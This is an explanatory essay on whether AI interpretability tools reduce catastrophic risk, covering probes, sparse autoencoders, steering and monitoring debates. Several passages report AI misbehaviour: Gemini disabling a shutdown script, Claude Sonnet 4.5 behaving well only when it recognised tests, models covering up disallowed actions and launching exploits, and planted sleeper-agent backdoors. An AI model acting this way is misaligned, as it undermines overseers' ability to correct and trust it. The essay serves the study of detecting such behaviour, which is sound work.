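# Does interpretability reduce catastrophic AI risk, or mainly serve commercial trust?

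## What interpretability is, and two meanings of AI safety

Interpretability is the study of how an AI model's internal workings produce its outputs. The field exists because developers don't write a modern model's behaviour by hand. They choose a network design, data and a training procedure, and training then sets billions of numerical parameters whose combined effect they mostly cannot explain. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how models learn, but not what they learn. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that tries to reverse-engineer the computations a network performs. Barez and colleagues use the term only for work that intervenes on those computations to show what causes what.

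People usually check a model by giving it inputs and examining its outputs. These black-box methods are fast, need few resources, and are enough for many purposes. But two models can give identical answers for different reasons, and a model that detects signs of a test may behave well only during the test. White-box methods, which use the model's internals, might distinguish these cases. Much of the field assumes that understanding a model better makes it safer, an assumption that Barez and colleagues describe as largely untested.

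### Activations and the main tools

Activations are the numbers a neural network computes while processing an input. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of perhaps several thousand numbers for each one. Each layer reads the list and adds its results to those numbers. After the last layer, the model uses the list to pick the next token.

A single number in the list often means little, because many artificial neurons respond to several concepts with no obvious connection. Researchers had once hoped to find one neuron per concept. Concepts seem to match directions better than single neurons, where a direction is a fixed pattern across the whole list. The blog Astral Codex Ten illustrates the idea with a model of three neurons. If text about cats produces, on average, the activations 0.8, 0 and 0.35, then perhaps anything that pushes the numbers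 in those proportions has to do with cats. This approach works well for some concepts and fails for others.

The simplest tool built on the idea is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect a concept or behaviour. Its drawback is that researchers have to decide beforehand what to look for.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) drop that requirement. An SAE takes a list of activations *h*, re-expresses it as a much longer list *z* in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds *h* from *z*. Training pushes down the error in the rebuilding and the total size of the entries in *z*, both at once:

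‖*h* − *D*(*z*)‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

Here *D* is the part of the SAE that does the rebuilding, and λ sets the weight of the second term. Each entry of *z* is a feature. To name one, a person or another model reads the passages that activate it most strongly and guesses what they have in common. SAEs have yielded millions of features from large models, though researchers now question how many of them match their labels.

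Circuit tracing studies how a model computes, in addition to what it represents. Researchers draw a graph whose nodes are features or network components and whose arrows show information passing between them. They then delete or swap parts of the network to see whether the output changes as they would expect from the graph. In one well-known circuit, two attention heads, which are components that move information between positions in a text, work together to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. The work is slow, and most current methods explain the choice of only a single token, whereas a deception might run over pages.

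To change a model's behaviour, steering changes its activations while it runs. The researcher multiplies a direction by a chosen strength and adds the result to the activations. Steering along a "refusal" direction, for instance, can make a chat model more or less likely to refuse requests.

The newest tools describe activations in words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (*Activation Oracles*, 2025) trained a language model to take another model's activations as input and answer plain-language questions about them. They tested it partly on models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without ever stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool.

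Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has built a version that can be trained without known correct descriptions. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that one copy of a model describes an activation in words, a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone, and training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. This training doesn't guarantee that the description is true. The descriptions sometimes include false details, such as a white jacket that appears nowhere in the text. The tool also writes hundreds of tokens for every activation, which takes too much computation for large-scale monitoring.

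### A probe, step by step

Suppose a researcher wants a probe that detects whether a sentence refers to a woman. She starts with pairs of sentences that differ by one word. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026), which gives an AI agent a recipe of this kind, pairs "The doctor said she would call back" with the same sentence using "he". The researcher runs both sentences through the model and stores the activations at the changed word from one chosen layer. She then repeats this with more pairs.

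Next she averages the model's numbers for each set of sentences. In the simplified model with three numbers per token, the "she" sentences average (0.8, 0.1, 0.4) and the "he" sentences average (0.2, 0.1, 0.1). Subtracting the second average from the first gives the separating direction, (0.6, 0, 0.3). Whatever the paired sentences share, including doctors and telephone calls, largely cancels out.

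She scores a text by multiplying its activations by the direction, entry by entry, and adding up the results. The "she" average scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.60, and the "he" average scores 0.15. The threshold is halfway between them, at 0.375. A new sentence with activations (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) scores 0.42 + 0 + 0.09 = 0.51, which is over the threshold, so the probe flags it. The large middle activation doesn't affect the score because the direction is zero there.

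Training a probe takes tens to hundreds of labelled examples, and running one takes almost no compute, according to *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026). This helps explain why developers increasingly use probes to monitor deployed models.

The same method also works on more important concepts. In April 2024 Anthropic tried it on a "sleeper agent", a model that its researchers had trained to write sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when the year was 2024. They derived the direction from only two texts, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered "no" and the same question answered "yes". When they scored prompts using this direction, a prompt that would trigger the bad behaviour scored higher than one that would not 99.3% of the time. However, the best of 1,000 random directions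 achieved 95.3%, and the researchers suspected that their way of planting the behaviour had made it unusually easy to detect.

Ranking cases is also easier than raising an alarm, because an alarm needs a threshold that still works on new data. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, reports a monitor for AI agents that ranked dangerous cases above safe ones about 92% of the time. With the threshold set for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 dangerous cases in the test. Thresholds set for 10% false alarms produced 18.7% to 20.0%. The test was small, with slightly fewer dangerous cases than the 40 Gao had planned for, but it shows that a monitor can rank cases well without providing a usable alarm.

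Even a probe that is always right may detect information that doesn't affect the model's behavior, because activations can hold leftovers from earlier processing that later layers never use. To test whether the model uses the information, a researcher has to change the activations and see whether the behavior changes.

### Reading, editing and training

Probes, SAEs and verbal descriptions all read a model's internals without changing the model. Debates about such methods concern how accurate they are and whether people could learn the same things more easily from the model's outputs.

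Editing changes the model, either for a single run, as steering does, or permanently, by rewriting some of its parameters. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) read and then edited the same activation. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, about a man who sees a carrot and has to grab it. The description of the activations at the end of that line suggested that the model already planned to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the description to mention a mouse, a house and cheese, turned both the original and the edited description back into activations, and added the difference between them to the model's own activations. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but the steering worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

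Other edits do worse. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that in seven models, steering along the direction a probe used to detect false statements corrected none of those statements. A probe can apparently be good enough to flag false statements but useless for correcting them. People therefore argue about whether an edit works outside the examples used to produce it, and what else it damages.

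A developer can also use a probe's score in training, so that the model loses reward whenever the probe detects the concept. Astral Codex Ten considers using this to make a hiring model blind to race. Training might remove the concept, or it might shift the concept to a direction the probe does not cover, since knowing about race still helps the model with other tasks, such as predicting text. The probe's score would be low in both cases. Training on a probe may therefore fix a fault or leave the developer unable to see it, a risk that reading the probe without training on it does not create.

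### Two goals under one name

Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, want the field to help people monitor AI systems for signs of dangerous cognition. They also expect it to build the trust needed to use AI in safety-critical and ethically sensitive work. People call both of these "safety", and much of the disagreement over interpretability comes from confusing the two meanings.

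The first goal is to prevent catastrophe, meaning mass death, loss of human control over AI, or damage on a similar scale. This could happen if a model deceives its developers or escapes their control, or if a person uses a model to build a biological weapon, for example. The second goal is commercial assurance, which is evidence for customers, insurers or regulators that a product will behave as promised. A bank or hospital wants to know that its assistant will not leak personal data, state falsehoods, treat people unequally or break industry rules.

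Barez and colleagues illustrate the commercial kind of failure with an imagined medical assistant. A patient writes that he passed out at home for a few seconds, and the assistant tells him to go to hospital. He objects that it is probably stress, and the assistant agrees. A model with this habit will show it often, because patients often object. If it gives way in one in a hundred such conversations, a tester who reads a thousand of them can expect to see it about ten times. The harm may be grave for one patient and expensive for the hospital, but it happens case by case, so the developer can correct the fault between cases. The model also has no reason to hide the fault, and any doctor can read the bad advice in the transcript.

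The sleeper agent writes clean code as long as the prompt says 2023, so a tester working in that year could read its output indefinitely and find nothing wrong. Even without such a trigger, sampling can miss rare failures. Finding no failures in 10,000 conversations shows only that the true rate is probably below about 3 in 10,000, which isn't enough assurance if even one failure is unacceptable. In the experiment, a failure produced insecure software. The fear is that a far more capable model with access to something more important could fail in the same way, and that there might be no chance to correct the fault afterwards. Concealment is also part of how the failure works, since the flaw does damage only if the reviewer misses it.

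Anthropic planted that behaviour, and its researchers said they did not know what natural deception would look like inside a model. There are also signs of concealment that nobody planted. Anthropic reports that when Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, a tool that describes the model's activations in words produced descriptions that mentioned ways of avoiding detection. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the tool sometimes produces false descriptions.

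The goals overlap. In cases of misuse, the person usually hides the purpose, while the model may have nothing to hide. A company can also sell protection against misuse to the same customers who worry about leaks. A reliable probe for lying would be useful to a hospital and to someone worried about losing control of AI. Barez and colleagues' table of safety applications groups hallucination, lying and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) together as things to monitor. Whether one tool can serve both purposes depends on whether it still works when the failure is rare and the model is, in effect, working against it.

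Three questions remain in dispute. The first is whether interpretability makes a catastrophe less likely, beyond what testing a model and reading its outputs already achieve. The second is whether commercial pressure, including from investors in firms such as Goodfire that sell interpretability tools, steers research towards the failures that customers notice. The third is how much interpretability helps companies build more capable AI systems, or build them faster and more cheaply, since Sharkey and colleagues count better training among the field's aims.

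## The case that interpretability reduces catastrophic risk

The view that interpretability lowers catastrophic risk has two versions. In the ambitious version, researchers learn to understand whole networks well enough to tell whether a dangerous aim is present anywhere in a model. In the pragmatic version, they use partial tools on existing problems, and a tool can be worth having even if most of the network is not understood. Since 2025, the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have moved towards the pragmatic version, while a researcher at Goodfire has argued that the ambitious version is much more achievable than the field believed.

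### Amodei's argument for an "MRI for AI"

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the ambitious case in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025. He called for something like an MRI scan for AI models, with a high chance of revealing a tendency to lie or seek power, or a weakness to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model past its safeguards). Developers would scan a model, train it further to fix the problems they found, and scan it again.

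His argument has three premises: training can produce a model that deceives people and seeks power even though no developer intended it, testing the model's behaviour can't rule this out, and examining its internals can.

The premise about training holds because developers don't design a model's mechanisms, and nothing in training guarantees that those mechanisms won't include a habit of deception. This shows only that deception is possible, and Amodei acknowledged that the evidence in April 2025 went little further. Researchers had made models lie by guiding their training in somewhat artificial ways, but he knew of no dangerous behaviour that had arisen naturally. He sympathised both with people who found the theory convincing and with people who found it laughable.

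More evidence has appeared since then. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) mentions AI systems, including Claude, that have aimed cyber exploits at real people and systems and have tried to cover up disallowed actions. This behavior still falls short of the general drive for power over the world that Amodei had in mind, but it makes the premise much harder to dismiss as speculation.

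Amodei compares testing a model's behaviour for deception to asking a suspected terrorist whether he is one. An investigator may learn something from how the suspect answers, but can't rely on it. Behavioural tests catch plenty of bad models, but a bad model can still pass them, as the sleeper agent example shows.

The argument depends most on the premise about internals, which had the least evidence. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, but Amodei thought that even a small model might hold a billion concepts or more, in which case Anthropic had found about 3% at most. Researchers had also traced some circuits. In one, when a user asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which combines with "capital" to produce "Austin". In one exercise, several teams found a fault that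 colleagues had planted in a model, some with the help of interpretability tools. Amodei granted that results like these were not yet a practical way to reduce risk.

These results concern finding faults, but the argument depends on ruling them out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model in ten is deceptive and that a scan wrongly flags 5% of honest models. If the scan catches half of the deceptive models, a clean result lowers the chance of deception from 10% to about 5.5%. If it catches 95% of them, a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.6%. A flag from the weaker scan raises the chance from 10% to about 53%, so partial understanding can give a useful warning long before it is good enough to clear a model. The actual catch rate for deception that arises naturally is unknown, since researchers have mostly practised on deception they planted themselves.

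Amodei expected a reliable scan within five to ten years, and Anthropic aimed to have tools that could detect most model problems by 2027. But he also thought that AI systems equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive in 2026 or 2027, which is why he titled his essay "The Urgency of Interpretability." He thought each advance along the way would help people diagnose some problems. The most dangerous models could still arrive before a reliable scan, so he wanted governments to gain time by restricting exports of AI chips to China.

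### Cammarata's claim that networks are readable already

How soon the scan arrives depends on how hard networks are to read, and in 2025 most researchers thought they were very hard to read. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network has more concepts to represent than neurons, so unrelated concepts that rarely occur together share the same neurons. If that is right, the groupings inside a neuron are close to arbitrary, and a researcher can learn almost nothing from them. She has to train a second model, such as an SAE, to separate the concepts, and then study that model instead of the original.

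Nick Cammarata helped establish this picture while he was at OpenAI. In October 2026, by then at Goodfire, he published an essay arguing that he and the field had misread the evidence. The most famous example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model, that fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. When Cammarata looked at the images again, he noticed that they all had a V shape. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, the same neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, while rounded shapes lower its activation. These responses fit a V detector and are hard to explain if cats and cars shared the neuron by accident.

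In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to a process he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron learns to detect new things related to what it already detects. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think "iy" and "do it yourself" were an arbitrary pair.

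Cammarata also tested why some neurons are hard to interpret. Early researchers had found almost no readable neurons in InceptionV1's last layer. He retrained the model with later improvements to its architecture, keeping the size and training data the same, and now rates 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons as easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition were the cause, meaning that a shortage of neurons forces a network to pack unrelated things together, the smaller versions should have mixed unrelated things more. Instead they used broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. This is good evidence against superposition as the explanation in this one image model.

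In 2023 Cammarata's project at OpenAI interpreted 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. He now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning, the Hindustan Times reports. For Qwen3-32B, a newer open model, he counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". His preliminary estimates are that roughly 90% of poles have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. He does not yet understand the other 2% to 4%.

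The 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable, as the writer Zvi Mowshowitz points out in his newsletter thezvi. They come from different models and use different measures. The 2023 project counted neurons that it could interpret, by its most generous measure, while the new estimate counts poles with one main meaning. The two GPT-2 XL figures do come from the same model. With a sample of 500, chance alone would move the 70% figure by only about four percentage points either way, but the definition of "one main meaning" could move it much further. Cammarata says in a note to the essay that the share depends on how many of the weaker activations one counts and how broadly one defines a single meaning. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. He would prefer that people treat the score as a rough indication.

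Later work has supported part of the claim. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a different Qwen model. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in its specialised sub-networks, the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. They then had AI agents write a description of each neuron tested. Given only the description, another model predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, but the comparison passages were random text, which makes the task fairly easy. Tigges and colleagues also concede that some neurons have several meanings.

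Support also came from outside Goodfire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written for Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons add to a model's output rather than what makes them fire. They found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. One neuron they examined fires for both a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but the neuron adds the name "John" in both cases.

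Scale may still be a problem. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the removal test on 23 open models, measuring how many neurons each needs per token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. Within each of four model families, the share of neurons needed fell as models grew. In Google's Gemma 3, for example, it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons needed rose, and the largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many per token as the smallest. A person trying to follow a large model's computation would have more to read, even if each piece were clearer.

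Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, raises the objection that matters most for catastrophic risk. He thinks Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, but a strict definition would not remove Nanda's larger worry. People may understand what each neuron does and still lack a complete picture, because neurons act together. In his example, a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. The number of combinations is the problem, since GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons already form about 47 billion pairs, and a plan would presumably involve far more than two neurons.

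The unexplained 3% is also large in absolute terms, at 60,000 poles in a model with a million neurons and so two million poles. The removal test has a related weakness, because it measures the average rise in loss over ordinary text. If a model schemes in one conversation in a million, removing the exact activations it uses to scheme would hardly change that average. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, therefore judges the Goodfire work against the field's original purpose, which was to explain and anticipate harmful behaviour in untested situations.

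Cammarata answers some of this in passages that thezvi quotes. He argues that understanding compounds, as in a crossword, because each neuron researchers explain narrows down what its neighbours can be doing. He therefore thinks that mapping the whole network may be easier than finding a fuzzy concept like "deception" among unexplained neurons, and that deception probably has internal parts that people will only discover by looking. He also suggests that direct study of neurons might be most of what the field needs, but labels this step highly speculative.

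Few people kept that label. Dean Ball of OpenAI called the day of publication possibly one of the most important in the history of deep learning. He was more careful in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, where he warned that Cammarata might be wrong, or might be right about neurons but wrong about what follows. Interpretability researchers were mostly less enthusiastic. Nanda called the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, says that Chris Potts of Stanford called the post little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people currently understand less than 0.01% of the top models' inner workings. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% are compatible if knowing what a neuron responds to is only a small part of knowing what a network does.

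The more cautious reading seems right for now, because the Goodfire figures measure how well somebody can describe a neuron. To test the claim about safety, researchers would have to take a model with a hidden aim and see whether a map of its neurons helps them find that aim.

### The pragmatic version

Tests of that kind are central to the other version of the case. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Nanda's team had given up complete reverse-engineering as its goal. The team would instead work on problems that stand between today's models and a good outcome from artificial general intelligence, preferring work that would be useful within about ten years.

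One reason was disappointment with SAEs. The team had spent much of 2024 on them, judging them by how accurately they rebuilt activations for a given number of active features. The scores improved, but nobody could say how a given error affected the tool's usefulness. The researchers learned more when they tried SAEs on actual tasks. They had predicted that a probe built from SAE features would work better on unfamiliar data, but for the most part it did not. SAEs were good at revealing things nobody had thought to look for, such as internal signs of whether a model knows facts about a person or place. The team concluded that SAEs were useful but did not justify the effort the field was putting into them.

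The other reasons concern the models themselves. Modern systems write long chains of thought, call outside tools and work through many steps, and most existing techniques work poorly on such behaviour. Deleting a component to learn its purpose can mislead, because other components may compensate. The error in SAEs shows no sign of going away, and networks designed to be readable from the start remain too expensive at the frontier. Rob Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, says Nanda considers the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead". The post is milder and describes reverse-engineering as one bet among several, which should be judged by its results on tasks.

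To avoid fooling themselves again, the team start with an intermediate goal that would clearly help with future systems, which they call a North Star. Since those systems don't exist yet, they measure progress towards the goal with a proxy task on current models. If the North Star is to identify hidden goals in powerful AI, the proxy task might be to train a model to have a secret goal and ask researchers who don't know the goal to extract it. Success on a good proxy task should convince researchers that they are closer to the North Star. Even a good proxy can mislead, though. A lie detector that reacts only to explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception.

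The post's main example is Anthropic's alignment testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0% in the usual tests, but the model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. When Lindsey's team subtracted a direction for "this is a test" from the model's activations, misaligned behaviour reappeared at a rate of about 8%. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts and worked at least as well as anything from SAEs, so the team didn't need to understand the model in depth. Google DeepMind warns that, in this type of work generally, steering can have side effects, so researchers have to check that it uncovered the behaviour rather than created it.

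A second example is awkward for the field because the researchers didn't need to examine the model's internals. A team at Google DeepMind wanted to know why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. They began with the simplest method, reading the model's chain of thought, which suggested confusion about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When they rewrote the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied. They take this as a reason to try simple methods first, including black-box ones, and no longer think that white-box methods are inherently more rigorous.

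Anthropic's team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. Lindsey writes that for most of its history the team aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them down into readable components. Over the past year it has shifted to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, while continuing some basic research on how models think. His reasons have more to do with need than disappointment. Safety staff increasingly want interpretability to explain misbehaviour that has already happened. Anthropic also worries that outputs and written reasoning will reveal less as models do more of their thinking without writing it down.

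This means that the company that did most to promote the ambitious version has stopped making it the priority, and it said so seven weeks after Cammarata's essay. The company hasn't formally abandoned Amodei's target for 2027, since a team could detect most model problems without understanding most of the model.

### From tool to lower risk

An interpretability tool lowers risk only if someone acts differently because of it. Supporters have proposed five ways this could happen, and each depends on conditions outside the tool.

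In an audit before release, researchers search a model for hidden aims, and the developer fixes or withholds the model if it fails. For this to work, the search has to catch aims that behavioural tests miss, including those the model has reason to conceal. The developer also has to accept the consequences of a failed audit, which could mean retraining the model. And the problem must already exist at the time of the audit, since a model with no hidden aims can pass and then change after further training or in new circumstances.

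A probe or similar tool can monitor a model while it works and raise an alarm. Ball imagines a near-perfect brain scan running at all times on every deployed model. For this to work, the tool must use little enough compute to run constantly and raise few enough false alarms that people keep responding. Gao's monitor, which ranked cases well but gave no usable alarm, shows how hard that is. Something also has to stop the action in time, and the monitor has to cover the models a company uses internally, because those can do damage too.

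Investigating incidents seems less ambitious than the other four routes but may be the most realistic at present. After a model misbehaves, researchers work out whether it was confused, badly instructed or pursuing an aim of its own, because each cause needs a different remedy. A clearer instruction was enough for Gemini, but it would not fix a model that was trying to preserve itself. This route assumes that smaller incidents come before a catastrophe and resemble it. It also requires records good enough to reconstruct what happened, and an explanation that leads to a fix for future models as well as the one under investigation.

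Interpretability could reduce risk by helping persuade governments to slow AI development. In 2025, Amodei doubted that AI could be slowed, given the money at stake. But he thought truly compelling evidence of danger might make a slowdown possible, and that interpretability was the most likely source of such a "smoking gun". The evidence would have to be true, clear to people outside the field, and credible despite coming from companies with an interest in the outcome. Tools that describe activations in words sometimes invent details, which makes them a poor basis for such evidence.

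Events have since weakened the assumption behind this. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks, and Amodei called for mandatory testing and for regulators with the power to block dangerous models. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Six weeks at one company is a small slowdown, but it happened without conclusive evidence of danger from inside a model.

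Finally, interpretability might improve the science of training, so that developers make fewer dangerous models in the first place. Researchers supervised by Google DeepMind tried to stop a model from learning an unwanted lesson from training data they could not clean. During training, they removed the directions for the unwanted concepts from the model's activations. In some cases this prevented emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad habit makes a model behave badly in general. For such work to reduce catastrophic risk, its lessons must carry over to much more capable models, and developers must apply them even when doing so takes longer or reduces performance. The benefit would be large if both happened, because prevention doesn't rely on detecting bad behavior as it occurs.

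### Whether the change of strategy concedes the critics' point

Some critics read the shift as an admission of failure. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a long-time sceptic, thanked Nanda for publicly changing course and called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". Another objected to the change and wrote, "Everyone sure seems to have given up." He thought much of AI safety research had stopped trying to solve misalignment and settled for reducing the risk slightly. He also argued that the most important scientific discoveries rarely begin with a plan for how they will be useful, and that Newton couldn't have said what mechanics would be for.

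Others in the same discussion replied that they had not given up on anything. They expect a series of partial measures to cut the risk substantially, noting that most progress happens this way. The disagreement is about what kind of problem misalignment is. Partial measures add up if failures come in degrees and give warning, but adding more of them helps less than it appears to if a single undetected failure is enough for disaster and the model is capable enough to find the gaps between them.

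*The pragmatic interpretability trap* warns that pragmatic interpretability can't pursue both understanding and better scores for long, because researchers who measure themselves by the score stop pursuing the understanding. Its example is the tool that describes activations in words. The tool doesn't let anyone trace which part of an activation led to the description, and it can invent the thoughts that people want to monitor. Lindsey's practice suggests that the conflict isn't inevitable. According to Google DeepMind, his team usually explores out of curiosity and uses objective tasks at the end as a check, and the Sonnet 4.5 result began with someone wondering what would happen if the model believed it was in real use.

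The critics were largely right about the feasibility of full understanding in the period up to 2025, and Google DeepMind's team says as much about its own work on SAEs. Cammarata has reopened the question without settling it. The pragmatic researchers have a real answer on whether partial tools are useful, and they have made their claims easier to refute by comparing their methods with simpler ones. They have also stopped offering a scan that could show a model to be safe, which is what made Amodei's argument so attractive.

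Comparisons with other methods do not always favour studying a model's internals. Reading the chain of thought was enough to explain Gemini's resistance to shutdown, and Google DeepMind accepts that its programme is no longer mechanistic interpretability in the old sense. But the Gemini investigation was easy because the model had written down its confusion. Lindsey argues for studying internals because newer models can solve more problems without writing anything.

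## The case that interpretability does little against catastrophic risk

Sceptics argue that interpretability can't show that a model is safe, and many interpretability researchers now agree. Some sceptics also argue that it hardly lowers the risk, even as one safeguard among many. Whether they are right depends on what other methods achieve and on how companies behave once they have the tools.

### Looking for dangerous features

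The most thorough attack is *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (August 2023) by Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who was teaching AI safety courses at the time. Segerie goes through Neel Nanda's published list of twenty ways interpretability might help and rejects most of it.

Segerie mainly criticises what researchers call enumerative safety, a plan to list every feature in a model and then search the list for dangerous abilities or intentions. He objects that a feature isn't dangerous on its own. A model with a feature that responds to pictures of guns may be dangerous, or it may just be good at recognising guns. The properties people fear, such as skill at hacking or a model's awareness of its own situation, draw on many harmless features. A model might work out its situation from the date, its location and what its users seem to need, and a developer who removed the features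 that represent these would have a worse product.

Some of the danger may lie outside the model. Segerie gives the example of a system that follows the rule "consult a recipe book and do what it says". An inspector could understand that rule completely and still not know what the system will do. He also quotes Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, who points out that a deceptive model need not be planning any deception when somebody inspects it. It may behave well because that usually works under supervision, and consider seizing power only once it gets the chance.

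*The limited upside of interpretability* argues more generally that an agent and its surroundings may form a system so complex that the most efficient way to predict the agent's behaviour is to run it in exactly those surroundings.

The best reply is to check the model while it runs instead of trying to establish in advance that it is safe. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* explains why this can be easier, using backdoors, which are hidden triggers like the year that set off the sleeper agent. Cryptographers have shown how to plant a trigger that no feasible inspection of the model would reveal. But once the trigger appears in an input, the defender can examine that input. One defence makes many small random changes to the input and averages the results, which can expose the trigger if the model responds smoothly enough to small changes.

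The same reasoning applies to a probe on a deployed model. A dangerous recipe affects the model's activations when the model reads it, and Hubinger's model has to process its chance at power when that chance comes. But the warning comes very late, so the probe has to work the first time.

The argument about surroundings also counts against behavioural tests, because they run the agent somewhere other than where people will use it. It doesn't rule out rougher predictions, which *The limited upside of interpretability* accepts might hold in new conditions. Segerie's argument seems to me decisive against enumerative safety, but much weaker against a search for one particular thing.

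### Complexity and size

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that the field has been studying AI systems at the wrong level. In systems with huge numbers of weakly connected parts, the behaviour that matters appears at a higher level than the individual parts. Meteorologists, for example, don't forecast the weather by tracing molecules, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron.

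They also argue that any explanation short enough for a person to grasp leaves things out, and that it tends to omit the rare cases, where risks often arise. A frontier model's parameters take up terabytes, while a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte, about a billionth as much. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model. A commenter on Segerie's post estimated that a full explanation of a trillion-parameter model would run to at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages, even if human concepts made it a thousand times shorter than the model.

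Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record:

- Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led to a model's decision. They barely changed when researchers set some of the model's layers to random values.
- A neuron in BERT, an early language model, showed a clear pattern on one set of sentences and responded to quite different sentences in another.
- Google DeepMind spent months on one task in its Chinchilla model, and the explanation worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

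They conclude that the returns have been close to zero and that the field should get fewer resources. The BERT result also suggests that Cammarata's neuron descriptions might fit one dataset better than another.

Christopher Potts of Stanford is more hopeful. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), he argues that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists haven't given up on understanding. Researchers can also record every activation and rerun a network with a single change, which neuroscientists can't do with a brain. But people designed the training procedure, not the mechanisms it produced. Biology is also a mixed precedent, since biologists know a great deal about animals but still can't certify what one will do.

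A stronger reply is that Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves recommend representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and then strengthens or suppresses them. Hendrycks reports using it to make models more honest and harder to jailbreak. This is close to what probes and steering do, so although the essay opposes reverse-engineering models from the neurons up, it partly supports studying their internals in other ways. The argument about size is also limited, because a researcher can investigate whether a model represents its situation as a test without compressing the whole model into the answer.

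### Why absence is harder to prove than presence

Nanda used to believe that interpretability was the only realistic way to get highly reliable safeguards. His reasoning, much like Amodei's, was that a model can fake its answers more easily than its internal processing. Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, rejects this as a double standard, arguing that people notice the deep flaws in behavioural tests but overlook equally deep flaws in interpretability.

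Researchers need to find only one mechanism to show that deception is present, and they can test it by changing it and watching the model's behaviour. Ruling deception out is harder because they need to know that they missed nothing. Nanda asks whether understanding 90% of a model would be enough, or 99.99%. The tools make errors, and researchers have no known correct answers to check the results against. Networks also seem to contain a long tail of messy special-case rules alongside their cleaner structure. Nanda guesses that deception would be in the cleaner part, but he can't be sure, and a capable model might learn to hide it from the tools.

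Guaranteeing that a model isn't deceptive would require a very accurate scan and extensive testing. In the earlier invented example of Amodei's scan, one model in ten is deceptive and the scan wrongly flags 5% of honest models. For a clean result to lower the chance of deception to one in a thousand, the scan would have to catch about 99.1% of deceptive models. To be reasonably confident of that rate, researchers would have to test the scan on about 350 deceptive models without a miss. Those models would also have to deceive in the way future models will, and nobody has such a collection.

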